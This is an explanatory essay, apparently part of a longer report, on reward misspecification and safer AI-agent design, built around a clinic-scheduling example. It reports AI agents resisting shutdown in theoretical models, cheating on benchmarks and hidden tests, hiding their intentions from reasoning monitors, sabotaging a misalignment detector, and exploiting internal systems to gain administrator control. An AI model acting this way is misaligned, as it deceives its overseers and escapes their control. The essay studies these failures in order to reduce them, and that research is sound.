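Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot. Its designer rewarded it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, but did not think of lava. The training map had no lava, but 5% of the test map was covered in it. A robot that took the reward literally often drove through the lava. The robot using the method entered lava less often, because it treated the value it had been given for lava as unreliable, since any other value would have produced the same behaviour in training. The method also helped in a harder version where the robot had no lava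 detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. It worked less well when the designer defined the reward using a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target.

Uncertainty alone did not make the robot careful. If an agent cannot learn more about its goal, maximising its average reward is the same as pursuing the average goal with certainty. The researchers therefore had the robot plan for the worst of the plausible goals. But such a robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if its designer had never mentioned one. At the clinic, an agent that planned for the worst case would never ask, because reminders guarantee it 5, while a question followed by the right action guarantees only 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to designers to be key, so an agent needs a planning rule that leads it to ask when a question is worthwhile.

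### The off switch

An agent may learn what people want from their attempts to stop it, as well as from their answers to its questions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value to a person, U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it proceed or switch it off.

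Suppose the person is rational, so she allows the action exactly when it benefits her. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is then

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0)}

Waiting avoids the bad outcomes if the robot would otherwise have acted, and gains the good ones if it would otherwise have switched itself off. The gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

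If the clinic's agent could only cancel the bookings or do nothing, and lost nothing by waiting, Δ would be the smaller of 12p and 18(1 − p). That is 1.8 at p = 0.9 and 0.36 at p = 0.98. The agent would wait for approval unless it was completely certain, but a small loss from waiting or a slightly unreliable manager could make it decide not to wait.

The condition that the person is rational matters a great deal. The researchers' example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. In less extreme cases, the agent must weigh its own uncertainty against the person's mistakes. Suppose the clinic's manager gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and a question still costs 1. The agent then stops asking at about p = 0.92 instead of 0.957. If her answers were unrelated to what she wanted, the agent would gain nothing from them.

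Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent that knows too little about what people want is safe to interrupt but can't choose useful actions. In simulations, agents did best when their uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty hurt their performance more when they had more actions to choose from.

### What if the agent can learn without deferring?

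The off-switch result assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection.

Suppose an AI system considers three goals possible and begins to pursue one of them. It sees its programmers approach the off switch and concludes that it chose the wrong goal. The other two seem equally likely. To use invented numbers, a compromise between them might be worth 4, while letting people switch the system off and pursue the true goal themselves might be worth 7, because they know which one it is. If these were its only options, the system should accept being switched off. But it could also avoid the switch, study people until it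 knew the true goal, and then pursue that goal more effectively than they could, which might be worth 10.

A system that foresees this has a reason to resist now, even while it is still uncertain. Making the goal impossible to learn doesn't help, because the system would then pursue a fixed average of the possible goals and would gain nothing from people's corrections.

One reply is that a system that has learned what people want no longer needs their corrections, because people get what they wanted even if it resists them. This holds only if the system's starting assumptions eventually lead it to the right goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It has a reason to ask people which colour they prefer, but not whether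 they want paperclips.

The objection therefore shows only that uncertainty cannot replace a good set of starting assumptions, which are hard to write down for human goals in general. A clinic may be able to list most of what it cares about. For more ambitious systems, people might want a separate shutdown requirement that doesn't depend on what the system has concluded about their goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) proposes agents that do not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. The proposal would allow an agent to encourage such a request, which could be useful if the agent's own actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

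### What if the agent misunderstands people?

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how one programming error can remove an agent's incentive to obey. In its example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which and can advise the agent. In 10% of agents, a programmer has entered a plus sign instead of a minus, so the agent values the −50 outcome at +54. These agents take the risky action whatever the person advises.

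The disaster happens in 5% of cases and causes an average loss of 2.5, more than the agent could gain by working properly. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it, because the faulty agent is still certain that the risky action is better. More evidence about the person's preferences doesn't help either, because the agent uses the same faulty formula to interpret all of it.

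Carey compares this with an agent hard-coded to stop on command. The person orders the safe action and switches the agent off if it disobeys. This scores 1 with the agents that work and 0 with the faulty ones, averaging 0.9. However, it fails if the agent finds a way to avoid the switch. Carey also tried giving the agent the same reward for shutting down as it would otherwise have received. The agent then accepted the switch when avoiding it carried a small penalty, but avoided it when doing so brought a small benefit.

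A subtler error is to misjudge what people's behaviour reveals about what they want. A manager who approves every cancellation may want the cancellations, or she may be approving messages without reading them. Both explanations fit the same record. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that an agent can't settle such questions by preferring the simpler explanation. It also needs assumptions about how people make mistakes, which it can't learn from behaviour alone.

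Researchers can relax the assumption that people are perfectly rational. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) does this and also makes the game much faster to solve. Researchers can also test whether a model of people predicts what people do. For example, the clinic could include a few obviously bad plans among the agent's requests and see whether the manager rejects them. If she approves those too, the agent should learn less from her approval. None of this protects against an error that nobody thought to test for, which is why Carey wants a shutdown mechanism that relies on as little of the agent's other code as possible.

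### What if people can't see what the agent does?

The clinic's manager may see only the weekly count. If developers train an agent on her approval, it can earn a high score by making the count look good. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Lang and colleagues (2024) on how raters who are fooled into approving unhelpful actions encourage a model to deceive them. An assistance game avoids this in principle, because the agent's payoff depends on the person's true goal instead of their rating. The agent gains nothing by hiding cancelled appointments if it believes the manager would have minded them.

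The agent may still know things that the manager does not. Suppose it concludes that 30 bookings are duplicates and proposes to delete them. The manager can't see why, and she refuses any plan that removes more than 20 bookings. The agent learns about her rule from the refusal, but learns nothing about whether this plan is good, so an agent that only wants to serve her goal has a reason to go ahead. If it does and it is wrong about the duplicates, it will have overruled the one person who might have stopped it.

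A better agent would first show her the duplicates, so that her answer took them into account. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an agent in an assistance game is certain to respect shutdown appropriately. These include that the agent knows everything the person has observed, and that the person never asks it to shut down unnecessarily. An agent at the clinic could meet the first condition by recording what it had shown the manager, but it could also influence her answer by choosing what to show her.

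### Choosing whom to ask

The strongest version of this concern is that an agent could steer its own learning towards a goal that is easier to achieve. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) examined how agents might select the values they come to hold. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) treated the problem formally.

Suppose the clinic's agent follows the rule "the goal is whatever the manager says it is", and p is 0.5. A neutral question is worth 7.5, as before. A leading question, such as "Shall I clear out the bookings that cause missed appointments?", always gets a yes. The agent values this question at 12 − 1 = 11, because under its rule the manager's yes makes cancelling correct, but the question's true average value is −4. An agent that treated the answer as evidence would recognise that it learns nothing from a question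 that always gets a yes, and would ask the neutral one.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change, on average, which goal it ends up with. They call it uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not alter:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Here R is a possible reward function, h is the history of what the agent has done and seen, and the sum runs over possible worlds, μ. The history affects what the agent believes about the world, but the world determines the goal. This is a kind of protection against tampering, applied to how the agent learns its goal instead of to a score.

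To demonstrate the difference, the researchers put an agent in a small grid with two parents who can tell it which career to pursue. A pile of money gives a reward of 10 if the goal is to be a banker, and a stethoscope gives a reward of 1 if the goal is to be a doctor. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The ordinary agent adopts the goal named by the first parent it asks, and gives both goals equal weight if it asks neither. Another agent takes the goal to be whatever the mother would say if asked, which the researchers treat as the correct goal.

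| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it expects | True reward | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", and the agent knows this | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", and the agent knows this | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
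| Either answer, but they always agree | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent already knows the mother's answer but walks over to ask her anyway, because banking becomes its goal only once it hears her answer. In the second, it avoids asking a question because it already knows the answer and doesn't want it. Learning is riggable in both cases. In the third, neither parent is more likely to give the profitable answer, so the agent can't push the average goal in either direction, but it still listens to the wrong parent to shorten its walk. The choice of parent stops mattering only when the parents always agree.

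Real agents can also ask the wrong person. The agent that reset its own email account did this, though nothing in that case shows that it was looking for an easier answer.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest defining the goal by a counterfactual. An agent told to pursue whatever goal someone writes in an envelope an hour from now could write the note itself. If its goal is instead what that person would have written had the agent never been switched on, a note it wrote itself is no evidence of that goal. The clinic could similarly define the goal as what the manager would have answered if asked a neutral question the day before the agent arrived.

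The agent must still work out what the manager would have said, and someone has to define terms such as "neutral question" precisely. Preventing rigging also conflicts with letting people correct the goal. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. If the manager can change the goal next month, the agent could influence her decision, but if she can't, it may be stuck with her mistakes.

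### Assistants that infer a goal

Early assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built a Minecraft-style game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Each goal is a blueprint for a house, which the person builds from but the assistant can't see. Placing or removing a block earns both players a point if it brings the house closer to the blueprint, and loses them a point if it takes the house further from it.

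A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself made it slightly more active, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the person from building.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts the blueprint and the person's next action, and a search program uses these predictions to compare possible moves. They compared it with two assistants that learned by imitation, using a simulated person who completed about 90% of the house in each case:

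| Assistant | Blocks the person placed or removed | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Imitates people building | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the better-trained imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. AssistanceZero could also learn from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and after the person broke a single block, it removed the others at that height.

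The project also shows that a plausible model of people can be a poor match for how they behave. After ten minutes, real people had finished 80% of a house. Simulated people who maximised reward had finished 99% or more, while those who only imitated recorded actions had finished about 41%. A model that combined imitation with planning reached 75%, and the researchers used it to train the assistant. They had recorded only 18 building sessions, by five people, so the combined model may be less accurate when people build in unusual ways.

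AssistanceZero trained on thousands of simulated games in which the program had the true blueprint and could score every block correctly. The clinic has no comparable record of what it really wants. The assistant also learned only by watching and could not ask questions in words. Assistance games are supposed to improve on training with human ratings, but Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare the two because they could find no natural way to rate single moves in the building game.

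Language models can ask people what they want, but their training may discourage it. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that developers often reward a model for a single highly rated reply, which favours an immediate answer over a clarifying question. Some agents in HiL-Bench, for example, invented missing information instead of asking for it.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models on whole conversations instead. One model would play a user with a task the assistant can't see, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions early, because a wrong guess would spoil the rest of the conversation. For programming, the judge could be a set of tests hidden from both the user and the assistant. The assistant would be rewarded for fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed, if the hidden tests covered them. If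 they didn't, or if the assistant could fool the judging model, the reward would again be a proxy for what the user wanted.

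## What makes these loops safer?

Asking people what they want can improve an agent's objective, but some errors will usually remain. People can limit the harm from those errors by improving the evidence, making the agent optimise less, changing its training or restricting its tools.

### Checks the agent can't see

A held-out check tests an agent's work on data or conditions that the agent could not see. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build on their own earlier code, uses such checks because some of its tests come from public collections, and an agent could write a program that returns the published answers. The benchmark therefore also runs altered versions of these tests. For example, it changes the account balances in tests for the Ethereum blockchain, so a memorised answer will be wrong.

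A check stays held out only while agents can't find out what it contains. Rogero reports that METR found GPT-5.6 Sol putting exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests.

Even a secure check may not stop agents from trying to cheat. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, reports attempts to cheat on 15 of the 20 tasks audited. None of the exploits earned a reward. The attempts used 5–45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task, which may help explain why agents made them.

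Suppose an attempt at a shortcut takes a fraction c of the effort of the honest work and succeeds with probability p, and the agent does the honest work if the attempt fails. The expected effort is then c + (1 − p) times that of the honest work, so trying the shortcut saves effort on average whenever p > c. For example, an attempt that takes 5% of the effort only has to succeed more than once in 20 tries. Developers can change this by penalising failed attempts, but they must first detect them.

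### Trying to prove a claim wrong

An agent can also mislead people by choosing its analysis after seeing the results. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite goals. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other had to find no link. Both could decide whom to include, what to adjust for and how to measure depression, as long as their choices were defensible.

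| Agent's goal | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L more vitamin D | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

Both agents got the result they were after. In the same units, as here, the second agent's interval includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045. The second agent therefore did not refute the link, because its estimate was too imprecise to detect it. Fa and Culjak call the conclusions conflicting, but they report the two estimates in different units. Seeing only one analysis would still be a problem, because the reader would not know how easily the agent could have reached the other verdict.

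If the agents had been required to commit to their analyses before seeing the data, neither could have chosen the version that suited its goal. Fa and Culjak go further and propose a falsification-first standard, under which a result is incomplete until it includes the best attempt to refute it. The agent should suggest other explanations and run the checks most likely to disprove its conclusion. Researchers have often skipped such checks because they take time, but an agent can run many of them in very little time.

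Their best evidence that this is feasible is POPPER, a system that Huang and colleagues published in 2025. It designs a series of tests for a hypothesis and combines the results using e-values. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if there is no real effect. Suppose a sceptic says that half the clinic's patients will come whether or not they receive a reminder. The agent starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.6 when a reminded patient comes, and multiplies it by 0.4 when one stays away. If the sceptic is right, the average multiplier is

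0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1

The chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the agent checks it and whenever it stops. This protects against an agent that keeps collecting data until it gets lucky. Seven attendances in a row would bring the score to 26.8.

According to Fa and Culjak, POPPER validated hypotheses about as well as bioinformaticians with PhDs, and much faster. However, it only reanalyses existing databases. Such records could not show, for example, whether the clinic's vouchers themselves worked or only the text messages that carried them did. Fa and Culjak therefore want agents to design new experiments too, and to treat unconfirmed results as hypotheses.

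An agent could also meet the standard with easy tests. If a false claim would pass a test 95% of the time, passing is almost no evidence that the claim is true. Before each test, someone has to ask how likely a false claim would be to fail it.

### What tests and specifications leave out

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves each value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer saved the values. The benchmark had generated them from a single starting number, so the agent's program kept that number and recalculated each value when asked.

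Krentsel and colleagues find two faults here. The first, which they call a requirement gap, is a difference between what people want and what the requirements specify. Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever value a user gives it. The second is a model gap, a difference between the real world and the conditions that the evaluation assumes. The benchmark used predictable values, unlike real ones. The clinic's instruction has a requirement gap because it omits seeing patients. Testing the agent in a simulated clinic where someone always fills a cancelled slot would add a model gap.

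A mathematical proof shows only that a program meets its written requirements under the assumed conditions. It doesn't show that the requirements capture what people want or that the conditions hold in the real world. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify either in an open, changing world. People often discover what they want only when something violates it. For example, a manager may not realise that large refunds need approval until an agent pays one. A fuller description of the world is still a model and may leave out something else.

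Engineers can sometimes test every case. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so they can verify every sum, though this doesn't measure the circuit's speed or power use. Even when nobody can be certain that an objective fully matches the intended goal, the gap may be too small to matter. That uncertainty is a good reason to keep checking a system after release, but a weak reason to distrust a test that has predicted real performance well.

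Better requirements would not prevent every failure either. Krentsel and colleagues attribute the Hugging Face breach partly to a task that did not require solutions to come from within the test environment, but the agents' instructions already ruled out any method other than the specified one.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, explains why good checks are scarce. A useful training check must be cheap, reflect what people want and withstand an agent's attempts to exploit it. Software tests are cheap and fairly hard to fool but cover little of what people want. Language-model judges cover more but are easier to fool, and human experts are too slow and expensive. When the team used judges that were given the code and screenshots of web pages, models raised their scores by writing longer code. A judge that was given recordings of the pages in use did not have this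 problem.

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward function can remain effective as agents become more capable. It cites Rice's theorem, which says that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem gives this conclusion little support, because people can still prove properties of particular programs. Krentsel and colleagues cite such proofs for real systems, including the operating-system kernel seL4. The experiments better support the more modest conclusion that developers should keep updating their checks as agents find new exploits.

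### Optimising less

When a proxy works well for mild optimisation and badly for strong optimisation, developers can stop early. In one training run by the Qwen team, a coding model still passed tests at a high rate late in training, but the share of tasks it solved without detected cheating had fallen sharply. Stopping earlier would have avoided the fall, but the developers would have needed a second measure to know when to stop, because the test score did not show it.

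The formula for overoptimisation given earlier, R(d) = d(α − β log d), suggests which way to err. If the best stopping point is at distance d*, then stopping at x times that distance keeps a fraction

x(1 − log x)

of the best possible gain. Stopping at half the distance keeps 85% of the gain, while going twice as far keeps only 61%. This assumes that quality declines smoothly, and some agents' behaviour changes suddenly instead.

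In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, another way to limit optimisation. It needs a base policy, a source of plans that people already trust, such as what receptionists ordinarily do. The agent ranks these plans by its proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighted by how often the base policy would produce it.

Let b(a) be the probability of plan a under the base policy. The quantilizer chooses a with probability b(a)/q if the plan is in the top fraction, and never otherwise. No plan therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any set of harmful plans, adding up the probabilities gives

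P(harm with the quantilizer) ≤ P(harm under the base policy) / q

Suppose a receptionist would cancel a month of risky bookings with probability 0.1%. An agent that samples from the top 10% of the receptionist's plans, as ranked by the proxy, does so with probability at most 0.1% / 0.1 = 1%, even if the proxy ranks this plan highest, in which case an agent that maximised the proxy would always choose it. If the agent instead draws ten plans from the receptionist's usual behaviour and picks the highest-scoring one, the chance that any of the ten is harmful is also at most 10 × 0.1% = 1%.

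The bound assumes that people know the base risk and that the agent can sample accurately from the base policy. It also covers only one choice at a time. An agent that takes a 1% risk in each of 100 independent choices has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once, compared with 10% under the base policy. People can avoid this by applying the quantilizer to a plan for the whole period, but they then need a base policy that produces good long plans. The bound also assumes that a plan is about as harmful when an agent chooses it as when a receptionist does. This assumption can fail when an agent works at many clinics. A receptionist who phones a patient twice does little harm, but an agent that does the same at every clinic might overload the telephone system.

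### Staying close to a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies* offers a guarantee for agents that stay near a base policy. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under that policy, and measure gains in standard deviations of each reward under it. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It equals the new probability of each situation and action divided by the old probability, averaged over what the new policy does, minus 1.

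In the earlier example of attendance plans, the correlation was 0.8 and true values had a standard deviation of 4 patients. If the agent samples from the top 20% of plans, each becomes five times as likely as before, so χ² = 4. The average proxy gain is 1.40 standard deviations, and the true gain is at least (1.40 − 0.6 × 2) / 0.8 = 0.25 standard deviations, or one extra patient. If the agent samples from the top 10%, the bound falls just below zero, so it no longer rules out a loss. The true gain may still be larger, and with the independent, normally distributed errors of that example it would rise from 4.5 patients to 5.6.

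The new policy is also not allowed to do anything that the base policy never does. If no receptionist has ever cancelled a booking to improve the figures, the guarantee rules out the agent doing so.

The method worked in simulations. The table below gives the true reward in three of the five environments, where numbers closer to zero are better. "Close in actions" penalises unusual actions, which is how developers usually restrain language models. "Close in situations" also penalises the agent for reaching states that the base policy rarely reaches.

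| Environment | Base policy | No limit | Close in actions | Close in situations | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |

The glucose results show why the situations an agent reaches matter. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Caution limited the gains in the pandemic task, where the restrained agent achieved only about a tenth of the possible improvement. The table uses the best penalty strength the researchers tried for each method, which they needed the true reward to identify. Someone with only a proxy would have to estimate the right strength.

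### Changing what training rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action partly for the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to prepare an exploit several steps ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that incentive. The method's full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The two objectives for an action at time t are

ordinary: rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …

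MONA: rₜ + Aₜ

Aₜ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer at the time.

In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy to pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on held-out ones. In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then used the summary to decide on the loan. Nationality always predicted the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities, which let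 it use nationality in its decision despite the restriction. With MONA, it did not learn to do this, so it scored lower.

These were two-step tasks that the researchers designed to allow such exploits. In the programming task, they also told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. A third experiment used a small grid world that allowed longer plans, and there too MONA prevented an agent from blocking a camera to collect extra reward.

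MONA does not prevent exploits that take only one step. The programming model could still write code that just returned the expected answers, and the clinic's agent could still cancel bookings if that immediately improved its score. The exploit also came back in the loan task when the researchers made approval depend on outcomes. They replaced the overseer's judgement with the result from a fixed copy of the decision-making model, and the agent learned to signal nationality to that copy. MONA can also prevent an agent from learning a good plan that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for today's systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

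The Qwen team tried such monitoring during training. A monitor examined the commands, network connections and files in each run, and the training penalised suspicious actions, such as looking up the original fix. A reviewing agent searched for new tricks, which the team added to the monitor's list. These are the averages on three programming benchmarks:

| Result | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
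|---|---|---|
| Passed with no detected cheating | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with detected cheating | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at total passes would have preferred the model that cheated. But the same monitor was used to train the model and to count the cheating, so a model that had learned to cheat undetected could have produced similar figures. Rogero cites work by OpenAI researchers in which models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. The Qwen monitor checks actions, which are probably harder to disguise, but a second monitor that played no part in training would be a better test.

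### Permission to cheat

A model that learns to cheat may also learn other bad behaviour. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model hints on how to exploit its reward, then trained it on real programming environments. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model learned to cheat and also began to deceive people about its goals and cooperate with imagined criminals. When researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

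Further training on human ratings made the model behave well in ordinary conversation, but it still misbehaved in programming tasks. It worked better to tell the model during training that exploiting the reward was allowed, a method the researchers call inoculation prompting. This greatly reduced misbehaviour other than the cheating itself, while strict warnings against cheating increased it. One explanation is that a model that cheats with permission doesn't learn that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. The method doesn't stop the cheating, and Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why it works. Anthropic says it uses the method in training Claude, as a backstop for exploits it fails to detect.

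*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculation can leave the bad behaviour in place for certain prompts. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved much better in standard tests, but gave harmful answers to unrelated questions when told, for example, to be a truth-seeking AI. Telling the original model to be a truth-seeking AI had no such effect.

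Other common remedies had similar gaps. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes and the rest harmless. The model gave no harmful answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were harmful. Training a misaligned model on 10,000 examples of good behaviour nearly eliminated its harmful answers in standard tests, but the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%, when a prompt resembled the earlier code.

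These experiments used fixed sets of examples, whereas Anthropic's model learned from its own attempts and wrote out its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested each difference separately. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own wrong answers to trivia questions instead of another model's, its rate of harmful answers under the original training instruction fell from 21.6% to 11.6%, and similar or opposite instructions no longer triggered any. Learning from its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The gap may therefore be smaller in real training, but finding no harmful answers on standard tests is not enough to show that it has gone.

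### Narrower powers

Developers can also limit harm without changing the agent's objective or what it has learned. Krentsel and colleagues recommend treating the software that agents write as possibly compromised, giving it only the access its task requires, and releasing it gradually with a tested way to undo the change. These are established security practices, but Krentsel and colleagues don't measure how much they reduce harm from agents.

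Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three in which Claude models had reached the real systems of outside organisations. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but they did, because a partner had misconfigured the environment. Krentsel and colleagues argue that blocking outgoing connections and access to real credentials would have contained the damage.

Restrictions can have gaps, and an agent may search for them. According to Rogero, before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents had exploited an internal software system for more than two months and gained administrator control. OpenAI revoked that control and fixed the weaknesses it had found, but within days the agents found another way to send messages through the same system.

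Reversible actions need less protection. Suppose the clinic's agent is wrong 5% of the time, and each uncorrected mistake does as much harm as losing an hour of staff time. The expected loss is 3 minutes per action, or 0.3 minutes if staff can undo 90% of mistakes before they do harm. A one-minute approval is then worthwhile only for actions that staff can't undo, provided the approver usually catches mistakes.

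The clinic could make cancellation reversible by holding each cancelled slot for a day before offering it to someone else. It could also try the agent on a few patients first, although a small trial can miss rare harm. If an action harms one patient in 100, a trial with 20 patients has only an 18% chance of revealing the harm.

### Which measures lower the rate?

Staying close to a trusted policy has the best combination of theory and experiment, but it limits how much an agent can improve on what people already do. Removing a dangerous tool can be more reliable still, if the agent can't get the same effect another way. The evidence for the other measures is more mixed:

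| Measure | Does it lower the rate of bad behaviour? | Could it hide what remains? | Cost to useful performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out checks | They can deny the reward, but attempts may continue | Yes, if agents learn what the check contains | Small |
| Falsification tests | Plausible, but little direct evidence | Yes, if the tests are too easy | Time and new experiments |
| MONA | Yes, for exploits that need several steps | Less likely, but one-step exploits remain | Loses good plans that overseers don't understand |
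| Penalties from a monitor | Yes, by the monitor's own count | Yes | Fewer total passes, but more honest ones |
| Inoculation prompting | It reduces the spread to other misbehaviour, not the cheating | Yes, behind certain prompts | Not clear |
| Human approval | Only if people notice mistakes | Yes, if the agent controls what they see | Delay and staff time |

A measure that can hide bad behaviour may still be worth using if people also keep a separate check that the agent isn't trained on and can't influence. The clinic could remove the agent's power to cancel bookings with little disruption, because receptionists can handle the few cancellations that patients need. It could then phone a random sample of patients each month, including those who no longer have a booking, and ask whether they got the care they needed.
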